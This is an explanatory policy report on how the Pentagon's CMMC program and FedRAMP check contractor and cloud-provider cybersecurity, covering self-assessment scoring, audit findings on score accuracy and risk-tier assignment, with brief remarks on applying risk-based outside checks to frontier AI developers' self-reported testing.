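# Self-assessment and third-party certification in US defense cybersecurity rules, and their use as a model for frontier AI evaluation

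## What CMMC and FedRAMP protect, and the ways compliance can be checked

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a US Department of Defense program that verifies whether contractors meet the cybersecurity requirements already in their contracts. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Both programs require more thorough checks when a failure would put more at risk. Their design is also relevant to the newer question of how far a government can rely on what developers of the most capable AI models report about their own testing.

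About 200,000 private companies sell the Pentagon goods and services, from weapon systems to maintenance, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Roughly three-quarters are small businesses. Many contractors keep sensitive government information on their own computers, and US intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that foreign states were targeting them to get it. CMMC covers only unclassified information, because classified information has its own security program.

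### Two kinds of unclassified information

Federal contract information (FCI) is the broader and less sensitive category. It covers information not intended for public release that the government provides, or that a contractor generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service. One example is a delivery schedule that lists how many replacement valves a supplier must ship, to which depot and by what date. The definition excludes material that the government publishes and simple transactional information, such as the details needed to process a payment.

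Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect with special handling rules. The government may hold it, or a company may create or hold it on the government's behalf. An engineering drawing of a weapon part is a typical example. A machine shop needs the dimensions and tolerances to make the part, but a foreign military could use the drawing to copy the part or study it for weaknesses. A company's drawing of its own commercial product is not CUI if it did not come from the government or from work for the government.

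Drawings also show why CUI is hard to contain. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that her firm must send technical information to outside specialists, such as those who do heat treatment. In testimony covered by MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, she said a drawing "can't be neatly separated or redacted" without losing manufacturing details, although firms like hers are often told to share only what the supplier needs. The information therefore travels down the supply chain, often to very small firms. Witnesses at the same hearing complained that inconsistent markings lead companies to lock down an entire data package when only a small part of it needs protection. The markings matter because they determine whether a company has to meet 15 requirements or 110.

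### The duty and the check

The 15 requirements come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for federal purchasing. Its clause *52.204-21 Basic Safeguarding of Covered Contractor Information Systems* (2021) applies to any contractor system that processes, stores or transmits FCI. Most of the requirements are ordinary security practices, such as limiting access to authorized users and verifying their identities, wiping or destroying storage media before disposal, escorting visitors, correcting system flaws promptly and keeping malware protection up to date. The contractor must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that may hold FCI, except where they supply commercial off-the-shelf items. New solicitations have carried the clause as FAR 52.240-93 since February 2026, with the same 15 requirements, according to the law firm Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes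 Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

The duty to protect CUI comes from DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR. Clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to provide adequate security for covered systems and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. For a contractor's own network, adequate security means meeting NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology whose Revision 2 contains 110 requirements. The FAR itself still has no specific requirements for CUI, so individual agencies have largely set their own. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal that would add such requirements to the FAR. The proposal would use Revision 3 of the NIST standard, while CMMC still uses Revision 2.

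Both sets of requirements have bound Pentagon contractors since 2016. In 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements for CUI. Congress then ordered a consistent framework for contractor cybersecurity, and in 2020 the Pentagon established CMMC to confirm that companies were meeting their existing contractual obligations. It revised the program in 2024. The final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), published in the Federal Register that October, requires companies to hold a particular CMMC level to win certain contracts.

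CMMC's top level is the one exception, because it imposes new safeguards as well as a new way of verifying the old ones. Companies that handle the most critical CUI would also have to meet 24 of the 35 requirements in a companion standard, NIST SP 800-172, which NIST wrote with persistent, well-resourced attackers in mind.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the stage of CMMC that would have brought in outside assessors, but contractors kept the duties those assessors would have checked. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, lists among the surviving obligations both contract clauses, the 110 requirements, the posting of self-assessment scores and the annual affirmations. A contractor that had failed to set up a required safeguard before the suspension was still in breach afterward, but an outsider was less likely to find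 out.

### Four kinds of check

The lightest check is self-assessment, in which a company compares its own systems with the list of requirements and enters the result in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a Pentagon database. This is usually the cheapest option, and the assessors know the network, but they have an incentive to report compliance because their employer wants the contract. At Level 1, the company must meet all 15 requirements when it reports and may not promise to fix a missing one later.

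An affirmation is a formal statement by a senior company official that the firm meets the requirements and will keep meeting them. It involves no new outside inspection. It is useful because it puts a responsible person's name to the claim and makes the company repeat the claim between assessments. Under the rules published by the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, a Level 2 self-assessment lasts three years, but the company's status lapses if nobody affirms it annually. Affirmation accompanies every other kind of check in the program, including the most demanding.

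The rule also provides for assessment by an accredited private assessor, called a CMMC third-party assessment organization (C3PAO). A body called The Cyber AB oversees accreditation and training under a contract with the Pentagon. If the company passes, the C3PAO certifies it. The C3PAO has no stake in the defense contract, but its independence is limited because the company it assesses pays its fee.

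The last group is government assessors, who work for the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the agency that manages the Pentagon's contracts. DIBCAC handles assessments at the highest CMMC level, where the buyer inspects the seller directly. It also assesses the systems of organizations that want to become C3PAOs, which gives the Pentagon some first-hand knowledge of the private firms it relies on.

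The table compares the rule with what the Pentagon may currently require. Its description of the levels, as the Pentagon designed them, comes from GAO. Its last column is based on the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, the instructions that accompanied the suspension.

| CMMC level | Data | Requirements | Who checks, and how often, under the rule | In force since July 2026? |
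|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | FCI | 15 | The company, every year, with an annual affirmation | Yes |
| Level 2 (Self) | CUI | 110 | The company, every three years, with an annual affirmation | Yes; the highest level a program may require |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | Defense-related CUI | 110 | A C3PAO, every three years, with an annual affirmation | No; programs may require only Level 2 (Self) |
| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | Critical CUI | 110 plus 24 | DIBCAC, every three years, with an annual affirmation | No; programs may require only Level 2 (Self) |

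Level 2 has two rows because the same 110 requirements can be checked by self-assessment or by a C3PAO. The rule requires a C3PAO for any company whose CUI is defense-related. The suspension removes that distinction. It also removes the separate check for critical CUI, so the 24 extra requirements no longer apply automatically, although program managers may still ask for additional protections where law and regulation allow.

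Some outside scrutiny remains. The Pentagon has kept "select Government-led assessments", so the government may still assess a contractor that reports on itself. Prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the Pentagon, may also have required third-party assessment in their subcontracts, and Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) advises them to check whether those terms now go further than the Pentagon's. A September 3 memo ordered contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from the Pentagon's own contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) describes this step as harder to reverse than the original pause. The pause was still in place when the House subcommittee met in November.

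### How FedRAMP differs

FedRAMP covers cloud services, while CMMC covers contractors. A cloud service is computing that a customer rents over a network, such as file storage or email that runs on the provider's machines. An agency that uses one therefore puts government information on equipment it does not operate. An independent assessor, typically a private organization recognized by FedRAMP and known as a 3PAO, tests the service's safeguards and reports the findings. An agency official then weighs the evidence and decides whether to accept the risk of using the service, a decision known as an authorization. The official can refuse after seeing the assessor's findings, whereas in CMMC a C3PAO that finds a contractor compliant grants the certification itself.

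FedRAMP also has tiers, but they do not correspond to the three CMMC levels. They reflect how much harm a security failure would cause, and their controls come from a different catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. Both programs can be relevant when a defense contractor stores protected information with an outside cloud provider. A drawing on a machine shop's own server falls under the 110 requirements, but if the shop moves it to a rented cloud, the provider may have to offer protection equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate tier. The Justice Department alleged that the aerospace firm ILC Dover and an affiliate kept engineering and manufacturing documents with a provider without ensuring that it met this standard. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes the settlement, announced in November 2026, which followed from this and several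 other allegations. A contractor can thus need to check the protection of the same file under both programs, and evidence that the cloud provider is secure does not show that the contractor's own network is.

### Who should get the deeper check?

The Inspector General's 2019 finding is a reason to doubt that a contractual promise is enough, but it does not follow that every company should have an outside assessor. When the Pentagon redesigned CMMC in 2021, it estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, and many of the companies that would have to pay are small. CMMC therefore lets a company assess its own protection of a delivery schedule and reserves government inspectors for the most critical designs.

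Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time, pose a similar problem. They run many of the tests of whether their models could help someone cause serious harm, and they have a commercial interest in the results. Outside evaluation is expensive because it requires time, expertise and access to the model. If developers' own reports cannot be relied on, and it is too expensive to check them all, could outside evaluators choose which ones to check based on risk?

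## How a contractor scores itself, and how accurate the scores were

A contractor that assesses itself at CMMC Level 2 gets a score between −203 and 110. The Pentagon issued the scoring method in November 2019, according to a briefing by DCMA (2020), the contract management agency that houses DIBCAC. A year later, the Pentagon began requiring contractors with CUI to report their scores. CMMC kept the same scale, according to McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*, a law firm guide. Level 1 assessments are scored only as pass or fail.

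### From the network to the number

The company first decides which systems the assessment covers. The rule that introduced reporting, Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), calls for an assessment of each covered system relevant to the contract. For a machine shop that receives drawings by email, this could mean the mail account, the file server, the office computers and the terminal beside the milling machine. The shop can legitimately save money by keeping its drawings on two computers cut off from everything else, so that the rest of the network can stay outside the assessment.

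The next step is the system security plan, which describes the boundary, how the company meets each requirement and how the system connects to others. The plan is one of the 110 requirements but has no point value. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the online text of the scoring rule, a company without an up-to-date plan gets no score.

The company then judges the requirements one by one. A companion standard, NIST SP 800-171A, divides each requirement into assessment objectives, narrower statements that an assessor can confirm or reject. Multifactor login (a password plus something else, such as a token) has separate objectives for administrators' and ordinary users' accounts. A requirement is "met" only if the evidence satisfies every applicable objective, and draft policies don't count as evidence. A requirement that does not apply, such as one about public-facing systems at a company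 that has none, counts as met.

Some of these judgments leave room for discretion. A requirement with a temporary deficiency counts as met if the company has an operational plan to correct the deficiency and can show progress. A requirement that the company has not implemented counts as not met, even if it has a remediation plan. In a self-assessment, the company itself decides which of these cases applies.

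The arithmetic is simple. The company starts at 110 and subtracts the value of each unmet requirement:

- five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI;
- three points if the effect on security is specific and confined;
- one point if the effect is limited or indirect.

The rule lists 44 requirements worth up to five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. Only multifactor login and encryption can earn partial credit. A company that met none of the requirements would lose 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points, which gives the minimum score of −203. Because the weights are so uneven, a company can meet most of the requirements and still score below zero. One that met 87 but missed 23 of the five-point ones would score −5.

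Finally, the company enters the result in SPRS. Under the reporting clause, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), it submits a summary giving the score, the version of the standard, who did the assessment and the date by which it expects to reach 110. Pentagon buyers therefore see the total but not the evidence behind it. DIBCAC's head, John Ellis, said in Inside Defense's *DCMA to allow updates on scores for contractor cyber regime compliance* that companies could update their scores as often as they liked, but warned that buyers would see the whole history. CMMC added the senior official's affirmation to this procedure, and both remain in force.

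### An example

Suppose that a 30-person machine shop has a complete security plan and finds eight gaps.

| Gap | Points lost | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login covers only administrators and remote users | 3 | 107 |
| The shop encrypts drawings with a product that lacks federal validation | 3 | 104 |
| Nobody scans the network for vulnerabilities | 5 | 99 |
| Nobody analyzes the logs of user activity | 5 | 94 |
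| Staff may copy drawings to any USB stick | 5 | 89 |
| The shop does no periodic risk assessment | 3 | 86 |
| No alert goes out if logging fails | 1 | 85 |
| The shop has never tested its incident response | 1 | 84 |

The shop meets 102 of the 110 requirements and scores 84. If the owner had assumed that any encryption was acceptable and that only administrators needed multifactor login, he would have reported 90. If he had also ignored the USB sticks because they are not part of the network, he would have reported 95. Honest mistakes could have produced either score, and both are above 88, the minimum for a conditional pass under CMMC.

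### What the Inspector General tested

GAO traces CMMC to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors selected a nonstatistical sample of 26 from the 12,075 contractors with Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million, so the results cannot be generalized to the whole group. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the company held no CUI under it, or the CUI was on government equipment. They assessed the other nine and returned to a tenth company from an earlier audit. One of these ten also turned out to use government equipment, so the auditors could test security controls at only nine companies.

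All nine contractors had gaps in multifactor login at the start, and two closed them during the audit. Six let controlled unclassified information go onto removable media without proper safeguards, and six failed to fix known vulnerabilities on time. At one of them, which the auditors called Contractor G, 432 of the 638 vulnerabilities found in a July 2018 scan were still present in September. Of those, 370 were critical or high in severity, including one that had been public since 2015. An official there said maintaining a full list of unfixed vulnerabilities would take too much effort.

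But the audit is weaker evidence about self-assessment scores than its place in CMMC's history suggests. It came out more than three months before the scoring method existed, so the auditors had no scores to compare with their findings. They could compare their findings only with the contractors' promise to meet the standard, which the Pentagon had generally accepted without checking. All nine companies had deficiencies, and Pentagon contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance before they awarded a contract.

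Some of the deficiencies were also not violations of NIST SP 800-171. The auditors faulted seven companies for weak passwords and eight for how they locked accounts, partly by comparing them with the Pentagon's internal rules, such as 15-character passwords and a lock after 15 minutes of inactivity. The standard sets no such numbers for contractors. The office of the Pentagon's chief information officer rejected the recommendation to impose the Pentagon's numbers on contractors, arguing that government-wide CUI rules prohibited it. A contractor with 12-character passwords could in good faith have marked the password requirement as met. The findings on multifactor login and removable media are harder to dispute because the companies fell short of the standard itself.

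The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) found similar gaps at universities and research companies, including four contractors that did not enforce multifactor login. The contracts in that audit predated the duty to report a score, so it too tested controls rather than reported scores. The Pentagon was slow to act on the Inspector General's earlier recommendations. Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023) reports that some had been open for more than 1,500 days by October 2023, and that the outstanding items included having contracting officers validate compliance.

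### Checks on the scores themselves

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns a self-assessment "Low" confidence because the company generates the score itself. Government staff carry out the Medium and High assessments, which give more confidence but reach few companies. In its *Supporting Statement* (2021), the department expected 8,823 small businesses to fall under the self-assessment requirement and planned 148 Medium and 81 High assessments of them a year. At that rate, the government would examine the scores of about 2.6 percent of these businesses each year.

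A Medium assessment is mostly a review of documents. DIBCAC announced in 2022 that it would examine companies that had given themselves a range of scores, to see how compliant the industry was. Friedman (2022), in *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard*, reported that DIBCAC would ask for the security plan and supporting documents and judge whether the company was likely to be complying, without "actually going out and verifying the implementation". A reviewer working this way can catch a score that the company's own plan contradicts, but will probably miss a network that does not match a good plan.

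DIBCAC has published a ranking of the ten requirements its assessors most often found unmet (Henderson and Spence, 2022, *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*). Federally validated encryption is first, followed by multifactor login and the correction of system flaws. Seven of the machine shop's eight gaps are on the list. A company that failed all ten requirements and no others would score 74, or 78 with partial credit for encryption and login. The ranking does not show how many contractors had claimed to meet the requirements they failed, so it cannot be used to measure how far reported scores were from DIBCAC's own.

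According to the vendor blog DTC, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 when its actual score was −142. The 246-point gap shows that a self-reported score can be almost meaningless. Because the case became public through a legal settlement, it can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are.

### Surveys from companies with something to sell

Much of the remaining evidence comes from companies that sell compliance services or assessments. They profit when contractors worry about their scores, which is a reason to treat the companies' figures with caution.

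The longest series of average scores comes from surveys for CyberSheath, a compliance services company. According to MeriTalk, the averages were −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reported that they then rose to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. But the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94 percent in 2024 to 65 percent in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Only 67 percent of the contractors in the latest survey had submitted a score. Among those that had been through a third-party assessment, 63 percent said they passed on the first attempt, although nearly all had paid for outside help to prepare.

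Other surveys compare contractors' claims with their practices. In an earlier CyberSheath survey covered by Defense and Munitions, 75 percent of respondents said a self-assessment had shown them to be compliant, but only 21 percent had adopted multifactor login. If all the respondents held CUI, at least half of them were wrong about their compliance. But some may have meant Level 1, which does not require multifactor login. Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* compares the 96 percent who were confident in their scores with the 29 percent who had both a current SPRS submission and a FedRAMP-authorized platform. Kiteworks sells a data exchange platform. Its comparison is a poor test of accuracy because a company that keeps its CUI on its own servers may not need an authorized cloud service.

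Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check*, written from an assessor's client work in 2019, relies on assessments rather than opinions. It found that none of the companies was fully compliant and that they had implemented 39 percent of the controls on average. These companies knew about the requirements and wanted to meet them. They had also sought help, which companies that were already compliant had less reason to do.

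### Why scores go wrong

**Misreading.** A company can report a wrong score because it misunderstands a requirement. Encryption is a likely example, since a company may encrypt everything and still fail because its encryption product lacks federal validation. In an industry association survey cited by *Reality Check*, fewer than 60 percent of the participants had read the clause on cybersecurity, and half of these readers had trouble understanding it. Clearer guidance is the cheapest remedy because it reaches every contractor at once, while an outside assessor would catch the same mistakes one company at a time. The threat of a penalty might lead a company to hire an adviser, but it otherwise does little if the company doesn't know its score is wrong.

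A company may draw its assessment boundary too narrowly, scoring the systems it examined correctly but leaving out others that hold CUI. Peerless, another vendor, says many contractors lack the expertise to decide what belongs inside the boundary and overlook things such as cloud providers and connected outside systems. The Pentagon is partly to blame. The Inspector General found that Pentagon offices did not always know which contracts involved CUI and did not consistently tell contractors what kind they were handling. Better marking would help, as would an outside assessor who traces where the CUI goes, but an assessor who tests only the systems inside the company's boundary will confirm the wrong score.

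People who grade their own work tend to be optimistic and count what is nearly finished as done. One company in the 2019 audit had installed multifactor login software on 95 percent of its workstations. An IT manager might reasonably call that a success, but under the scoring rule the requirement is still unmet. People can make the same mistake with paperwork. Peerless counts at least 60 requirements, worth 164 points, that need policy documents, so a company with good habits but no written policies should lose many points. An outside assessor is the natural remedy, being able to ask for evidence and having no attachment to the work. A penalty may also help if it makes the official who signs the affirmation ask harder questions first.

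Guidance can't stop a company that knows its real score from reporting a higher one. A penalty can deter this only if the company is likely to be caught, and a 2.6 percent yearly chance of a government check is a weak deterrent. A third-party assessment before the contract award would make a false score much harder to report.

Many of the gaps in the 2019 audit belong under none of these headings, because staff had chosen to leave requirements unmet and told the auditors why. They said that multifactor login was a financial hardship for small businesses, or that the building's physical security made it unnecessary. One company let idle computers stay unlocked for an hour because employees had complained about retyping their passwords. These decisions would have produced a false score only if the company had then reported the requirement as met. The same score of 90 in SPRS could come from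 an owner who was confused, hopeful or dishonest. The audits and surveys do not distinguish these cases, so it is hard to say how much of the problem any single remedy would solve.

### Does self-assessment fail?

A company could report its score accurately and still have many unmet requirements. When scoring began, the Pentagon said there would be no "passing" threshold, according to the trade publisher PubKGroup. A contractor could satisfy the duty to report by submitting a score of 40 and a date for reaching 110, though it was still required to put the missing safeguards in place. If CyberSheath's negative averages are roughly right, many contractors were candid about how badly they were doing. Self-assessment in those years gave the Pentagon some honest reports of poor security, but it did not make contractors fix the problems.

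Contractors may not remain this candid, because since November 2025 they can lose a contract for lack of a sufficient Level 2 result, which gives them a reason to inflate their scores. The 2026 survey found higher scores and less confidence in them, as one would expect if scores were being inflated. One would also expect this if contractors had improved their security and learned how demanding the requirements are, and respondents did report less difficulty understanding them. Either way, the accuracy of scores from before November 2025 is a poor guide to the accuracy of scores now.

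The companies that the government has examined are also unrepresentative, and the bias could run in either direction. According to the final CMMC rule in the Federal Register, DIBCAC had assessed 357 entities by October 2024, including the Pentagon's major prime contractors. It chose them for their role in critical programs, for known threats or incidents, or because Pentagon leaders asked. Its 2019 pilot also covered some of the "largest contractors", according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. Large companies have security staff, so the average small supplier may well be worse, but the companies that DIBCAC picked after an incident may be worse than average.

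The evidence shows that a contractor's unchecked self-assessment is not enough to establish that its drawings are safe, but it doesn't establish what share of scores are wrong, or by how much. The case for sending an assessor to every company depends on those numbers. The Pentagon has kept some government-led assessments during the suspension, and it could get the numbers by having DIBCAC use part of that work to verify a random sample of SPRS scores on site. A random sample of 300 companies, fewer than DIBCAC had already assessed by 2024, would be enough to estimate the share of inflated scores to within about six percentage points.

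## How risk tiers are assigned, and who assigns them

The Pentagon office that needs the product, not the contractor, chooses the CMMC level. It does so before any company has bid, based on how sensitive the information in the contract will be.

### One contract, from program office to machine shop

Suppose an Army program office wants 500 hydraulic actuators for a military truck. The program manager, who runs the purchase, works out what information a supplier would need. (The decision may instead fall to the unit that asked for the goods, which the rules call the "requiring activity".) The supplier needs a delivery schedule, which is FCI, and engineering drawings, which are CUI. The schedule alone would require Level 1, but the drawings raise the contract to Level 2 because the most sensitive information in a contract determines its level.

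The contracting officer then writes that level into the solicitation, the document that invites bids. According to GAO, a bidder must meet the stated requirement by the time of the award. A company that thinks the level is too high can object or stay out of the competition, but it cannot bid at a lower level.

The company that wins the contract becomes the prime contractor and has to determine which level each of its subcontractors needs. The level depends on the information that will pass through the subcontractor's systems, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). A machine shop that receives the drawings needs Level 2, and a freight company that sees only the schedule needs Level 1. Under a Level 3 contract, subcontractors that handle the CUI need at least Level 2 (C3PAO) unless the government gives more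 specific instructions. Because the Pentagon does not publish assessment results, the prime also has to ask each subcontractor for proof of its status, which the subcontractor can print from SPRS.

### Self-assessment or certification

Whether Level 2 requires a self-assessment or third-party certification depends on how the National Archives' registry classifies the CUI involved. The registry lists more than 100 types of CUI, ranging from technical information about defense equipment to archaeological resources and taxpayer data, according to Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026). It sorts these types into groups, one of which is Defense. According to the Department of Defense's *CMMC Level Determination*, a short official briefing, CUI in the Defense group requires certification by a C3PAO, and all other CUI requires at least a self-assessment.

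A company that surveys burial sites on an Army base might hold only archaeological CUI, and under this test it could assess itself. The machine shop could not, because its drawings are controlled technical information, which the compliance vendor Summit 7 lists among the Defense types.

The test is easy to apply, but it does not account for how much damage a leak would do. Drawings of a truck's seat bracket and of a missile's guidance unit can both be controlled technical information, and a company holding either would then need an outside assessor. Crowell & Moring's *An Un[waiver]ing Commitment to CMMC*, a law firm's account of the Pentagon's guidance, explains that program managers may require certification for CUI outside the Defense group if the risk to it is high. They have no similar power to let a company holding only the bracket drawings assess itself.

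Few companies would have qualified for self-assessment at Level 2, since a supplier of military equipment will usually need technical information about that equipment. Summit 7 wrote that such self-assessments "Aren't Really a Thing". The company has an interest in contractors believing this, but the Pentagon's test also supports the claim.

Level 3 is for critical CUI. Its 24 extra requirements come from a standard that NIST wrote for information associated with critical programs or high-value assets. The program manager therefore has to judge the program's importance as well as the type of information it uses, so two drawings of the same type in the CUI registry could belong at different levels.

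The Pentagon can also waive the CMMC requirement for a purchase. Its own leaders make that decision, and a subcontractor cannot apply for a waiver, according to Summit 7. The contractor would still have to protect the information. Pentagon officials described waivers to GAO as a fallback if outside factors, such as a shortage of assessors, caused serious trouble. GAO replied that frequent use could defeat the program's purpose of verifying what companies do.

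### What program managers can require now

The Pentagon never fully applied the strict test for defense-related CUI. It planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years. In the first, which began on November 10, 2025, it expected some solicitations to require only a self-assessment even when the CUI came from the Defense group. A program manager could require certification early, but only after market research had found enough qualified bidders and subcontractors for adequate competition. The Pentagon could also accept a self-assessment at the award and require certification when it exercised an option to extend the contract.

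During this phase, the depth of the check depended partly on how many certified companies a program manager could buy from, so two managers with equally sensitive drawings could reasonably have chosen different checks.

The second phase would have made certification a regular condition of award from November 10, 2026, but the July suspension stopped it. Contracting officers had to remove C3PAO and DIBCAC requirements from open solicitations as soon as practicable, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* (2026). For existing contracts, they had to do so before exercising an option or at the next administrative modification. A program manager who sets a CMMC level today only has to decide whether the contractor will handle CUI, so the burial-site surveyor and the maker of missile guidance units get the same level.

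### How federal agencies rate their own systems

FedRAMP bases its risk tiers on the harm a security failure would cause. Before an agency puts information into a cloud service, it has to rate its own system under FIPS 199, a NIST standard. The agency considers three kinds of failure: the wrong people read the information (a loss of confidentiality), someone alters or destroys it (integrity), or users cannot reach it when they need it (availability). It rates each as low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. A companion standard, FIPS 200, sets the overall level at the highest of the three ratings.

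Suppose an agency runs a system that collects river levels and warns towns about floods. It rates confidentiality low because the readings are public. It rates availability moderate because forecasters could still get the readings by telephone, with some delay, if the system went down. It rates integrity high because an intruder who altered the readings could hide a flood until it was too late to evacuate. That high rating makes the whole system high. If the agency had averaged the three ratings, the system would have been rated moderate and had weaker protection against altered readings, the failure most likely to kill someone.

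CMMC would assign no level to the same readings, because the government publishes them and they are therefore neither FCI nor CUI. CMMC's levels depend on how confidential information is, while FIPS 199 also covers public information that needs protection from tampering. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports a related criticism from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, that the program was all about data and contained nothing on making a manufacturing line resilient to attack. For example, an attack that stopped the actuator factory for a month could hurt the Army even if it exposed no drawings.

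### FedRAMP's new classes

FedRAMP also used to sort cloud services into Low, Moderate and High. Its Consolidated Rules, published in June 2026, replaced these levels with four classes, A to D. Providers can already use the rules, which become mandatory on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the rules also call FedRAMP's own approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization.

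A FedRAMP class describes how much security evidence a provider has committed to supply, and how often. FedRAMP warns agencies that the class does not show how secure the service is. A provider with an excellent security program may stop at Class B because higher classes cost more and it wants to keep its government prices close to its commercial ones.

Providers can reach these classes by two routes. The older route, Rev5, uses the controls in NIST SP 800-53, and FedRAMP will stop taking new applications for it on June 11, 2027. The newer route, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which FedRAMP intends to be easier to measure and reuse. The table combines FedRAMP's guidance on the classes with the opening dates it announced in July (FedRAMP, 2026).

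| Class | Replaces | Usually adequate for | Yearly independent assessment | 20x route in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | Pilots, testing and uses with negligible risk | Optional | Open since August 3 |
| B | Low | Most Low systems | Required | Open since August 31 |
| C | Moderate | Most Low and Moderate systems | Required | Open since August 31 |
| D | High | Most systems at any level | Required | Pilot planned for late 2026, full opening for early 2027 |

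The agency with the flood system would normally look for a Class D service, which would have to be certified under Rev5 until 20x opens at that level. The agency could also consider a Class C service if it added its own safeguards, such as checking the readings against a second source before sending a warning.

### Where a cloud provider's own word is enough

FedRAMP relies little on self-attestation. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires every provider in Classes B, C and D to be assessed at least once a year. A private assessor recognized by FedRAMP does the assessment, except in extremely rare cases when FedRAMP may do it directly. The assessment is optional for Class A.

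Even a Class A provider needs some outside evidence. Under FedRAMP's certification rules (2026), it must have completed one of three reviews within the past 12 months: an earlier FedRAMP review, a review by GovRAMP (a similar program for state and local governments), or a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an independent auditor examines how a company's safeguards worked over a period of time. The provider must then explain how it meets FedRAMP's additional requirements, including seven Key Security Indicators on matters such as restricting network traffic and replacing passwords. FedRAMP reviews the application, but no recognized assessor has to confirm the explanation.

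FedRAMP also requires a provider to begin moving to Class B or higher within 12 months of a federal customer starting to use its Class A service. The outside audit will not replace the assessment required for the higher class. FedRAMP thus accepts a provider's own account of some safeguards for a limited period and mainly for low-risk uses. During the suspension, the Pentagon accepts a contractor's own account of all 110 safeguards for its most critical unclassified designs, unless government assessors select that contractor for a check.

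### Who chooses

A cloud provider picks its own certification class. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* advises most newcomers to start with Class A and move up when their agency customers need a higher class and will pay for it. A provider can therefore avoid outside assessors, which looks like a serious weakness in a program meant to check providers.

The provider's ability to choose its class is a less serious problem than it looks, because the provider has no say in how the agency rates the flood system. The agency rates the system first, then decides whether the provider's evidence is sufficient. A provider can avoid the assessor by staying in Class A, but it then gives up most of the sensitive work. Contractors have even less control under CMMC, since they choose neither the sensitivity rating nor the kind of check.

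In both programs the government judges the risk, and it can usually do so before hiring a contractor because it already has the information it wants to protect, such as the Army's own drawings. A government that sorted AI models by their abilities would lack this advantage, since a new model's dangerous abilities are unknown until someone tests it. In the defense programs, leaving the judgment to the government also removes a contractor's temptation to describe its information as harmless to save the cost of an assessor.

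### When the buyer gets it wrong

The Army's advantage disappears if its staff do not know which of their drawings are CUI. In 2026 a Pentagon task force asked for comments on reforming CMMC, and the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy replied that uncertainty about CUI was the concern small businesses raised most often. It said some Pentagon offices had treated publicly available information as CUI. Alex Major, a government contracts lawyer, told Federal News Network that officials put CUI markings in the headers or footers of their emails by default, whether or not the message contains CUI. A contractor that receives such an email may treat its whole mail system as covered.

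Officials have also failed to mark critical data, and contractors create new CUI as they work. If the actuator maker tests its product and writes a report on how the part fails under heat, the report may be CUI, even though it did not exist when the program manager set the level and nobody in the government has marked it. The company being assessed then has to classify the information itself, and Michael Lowell, another lawyer, said this requires contractors to make difficult judgments about their own engineering data.

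The comments to the task force are better evidence of excessive marking than of missing marks. Companies pay for unnecessary protection and so have reason to report it, whereas a missing mark saves them money. Outsiders are more likely to notice missing marks, and several audits, including one by the Pentagon's Inspector General in 2026, have found that the Pentagon fails to mark CUI properly. The two errors also need different remedies, because telling officials to mark less would lower costs but could leave more of the sensitive drawings unprotected.

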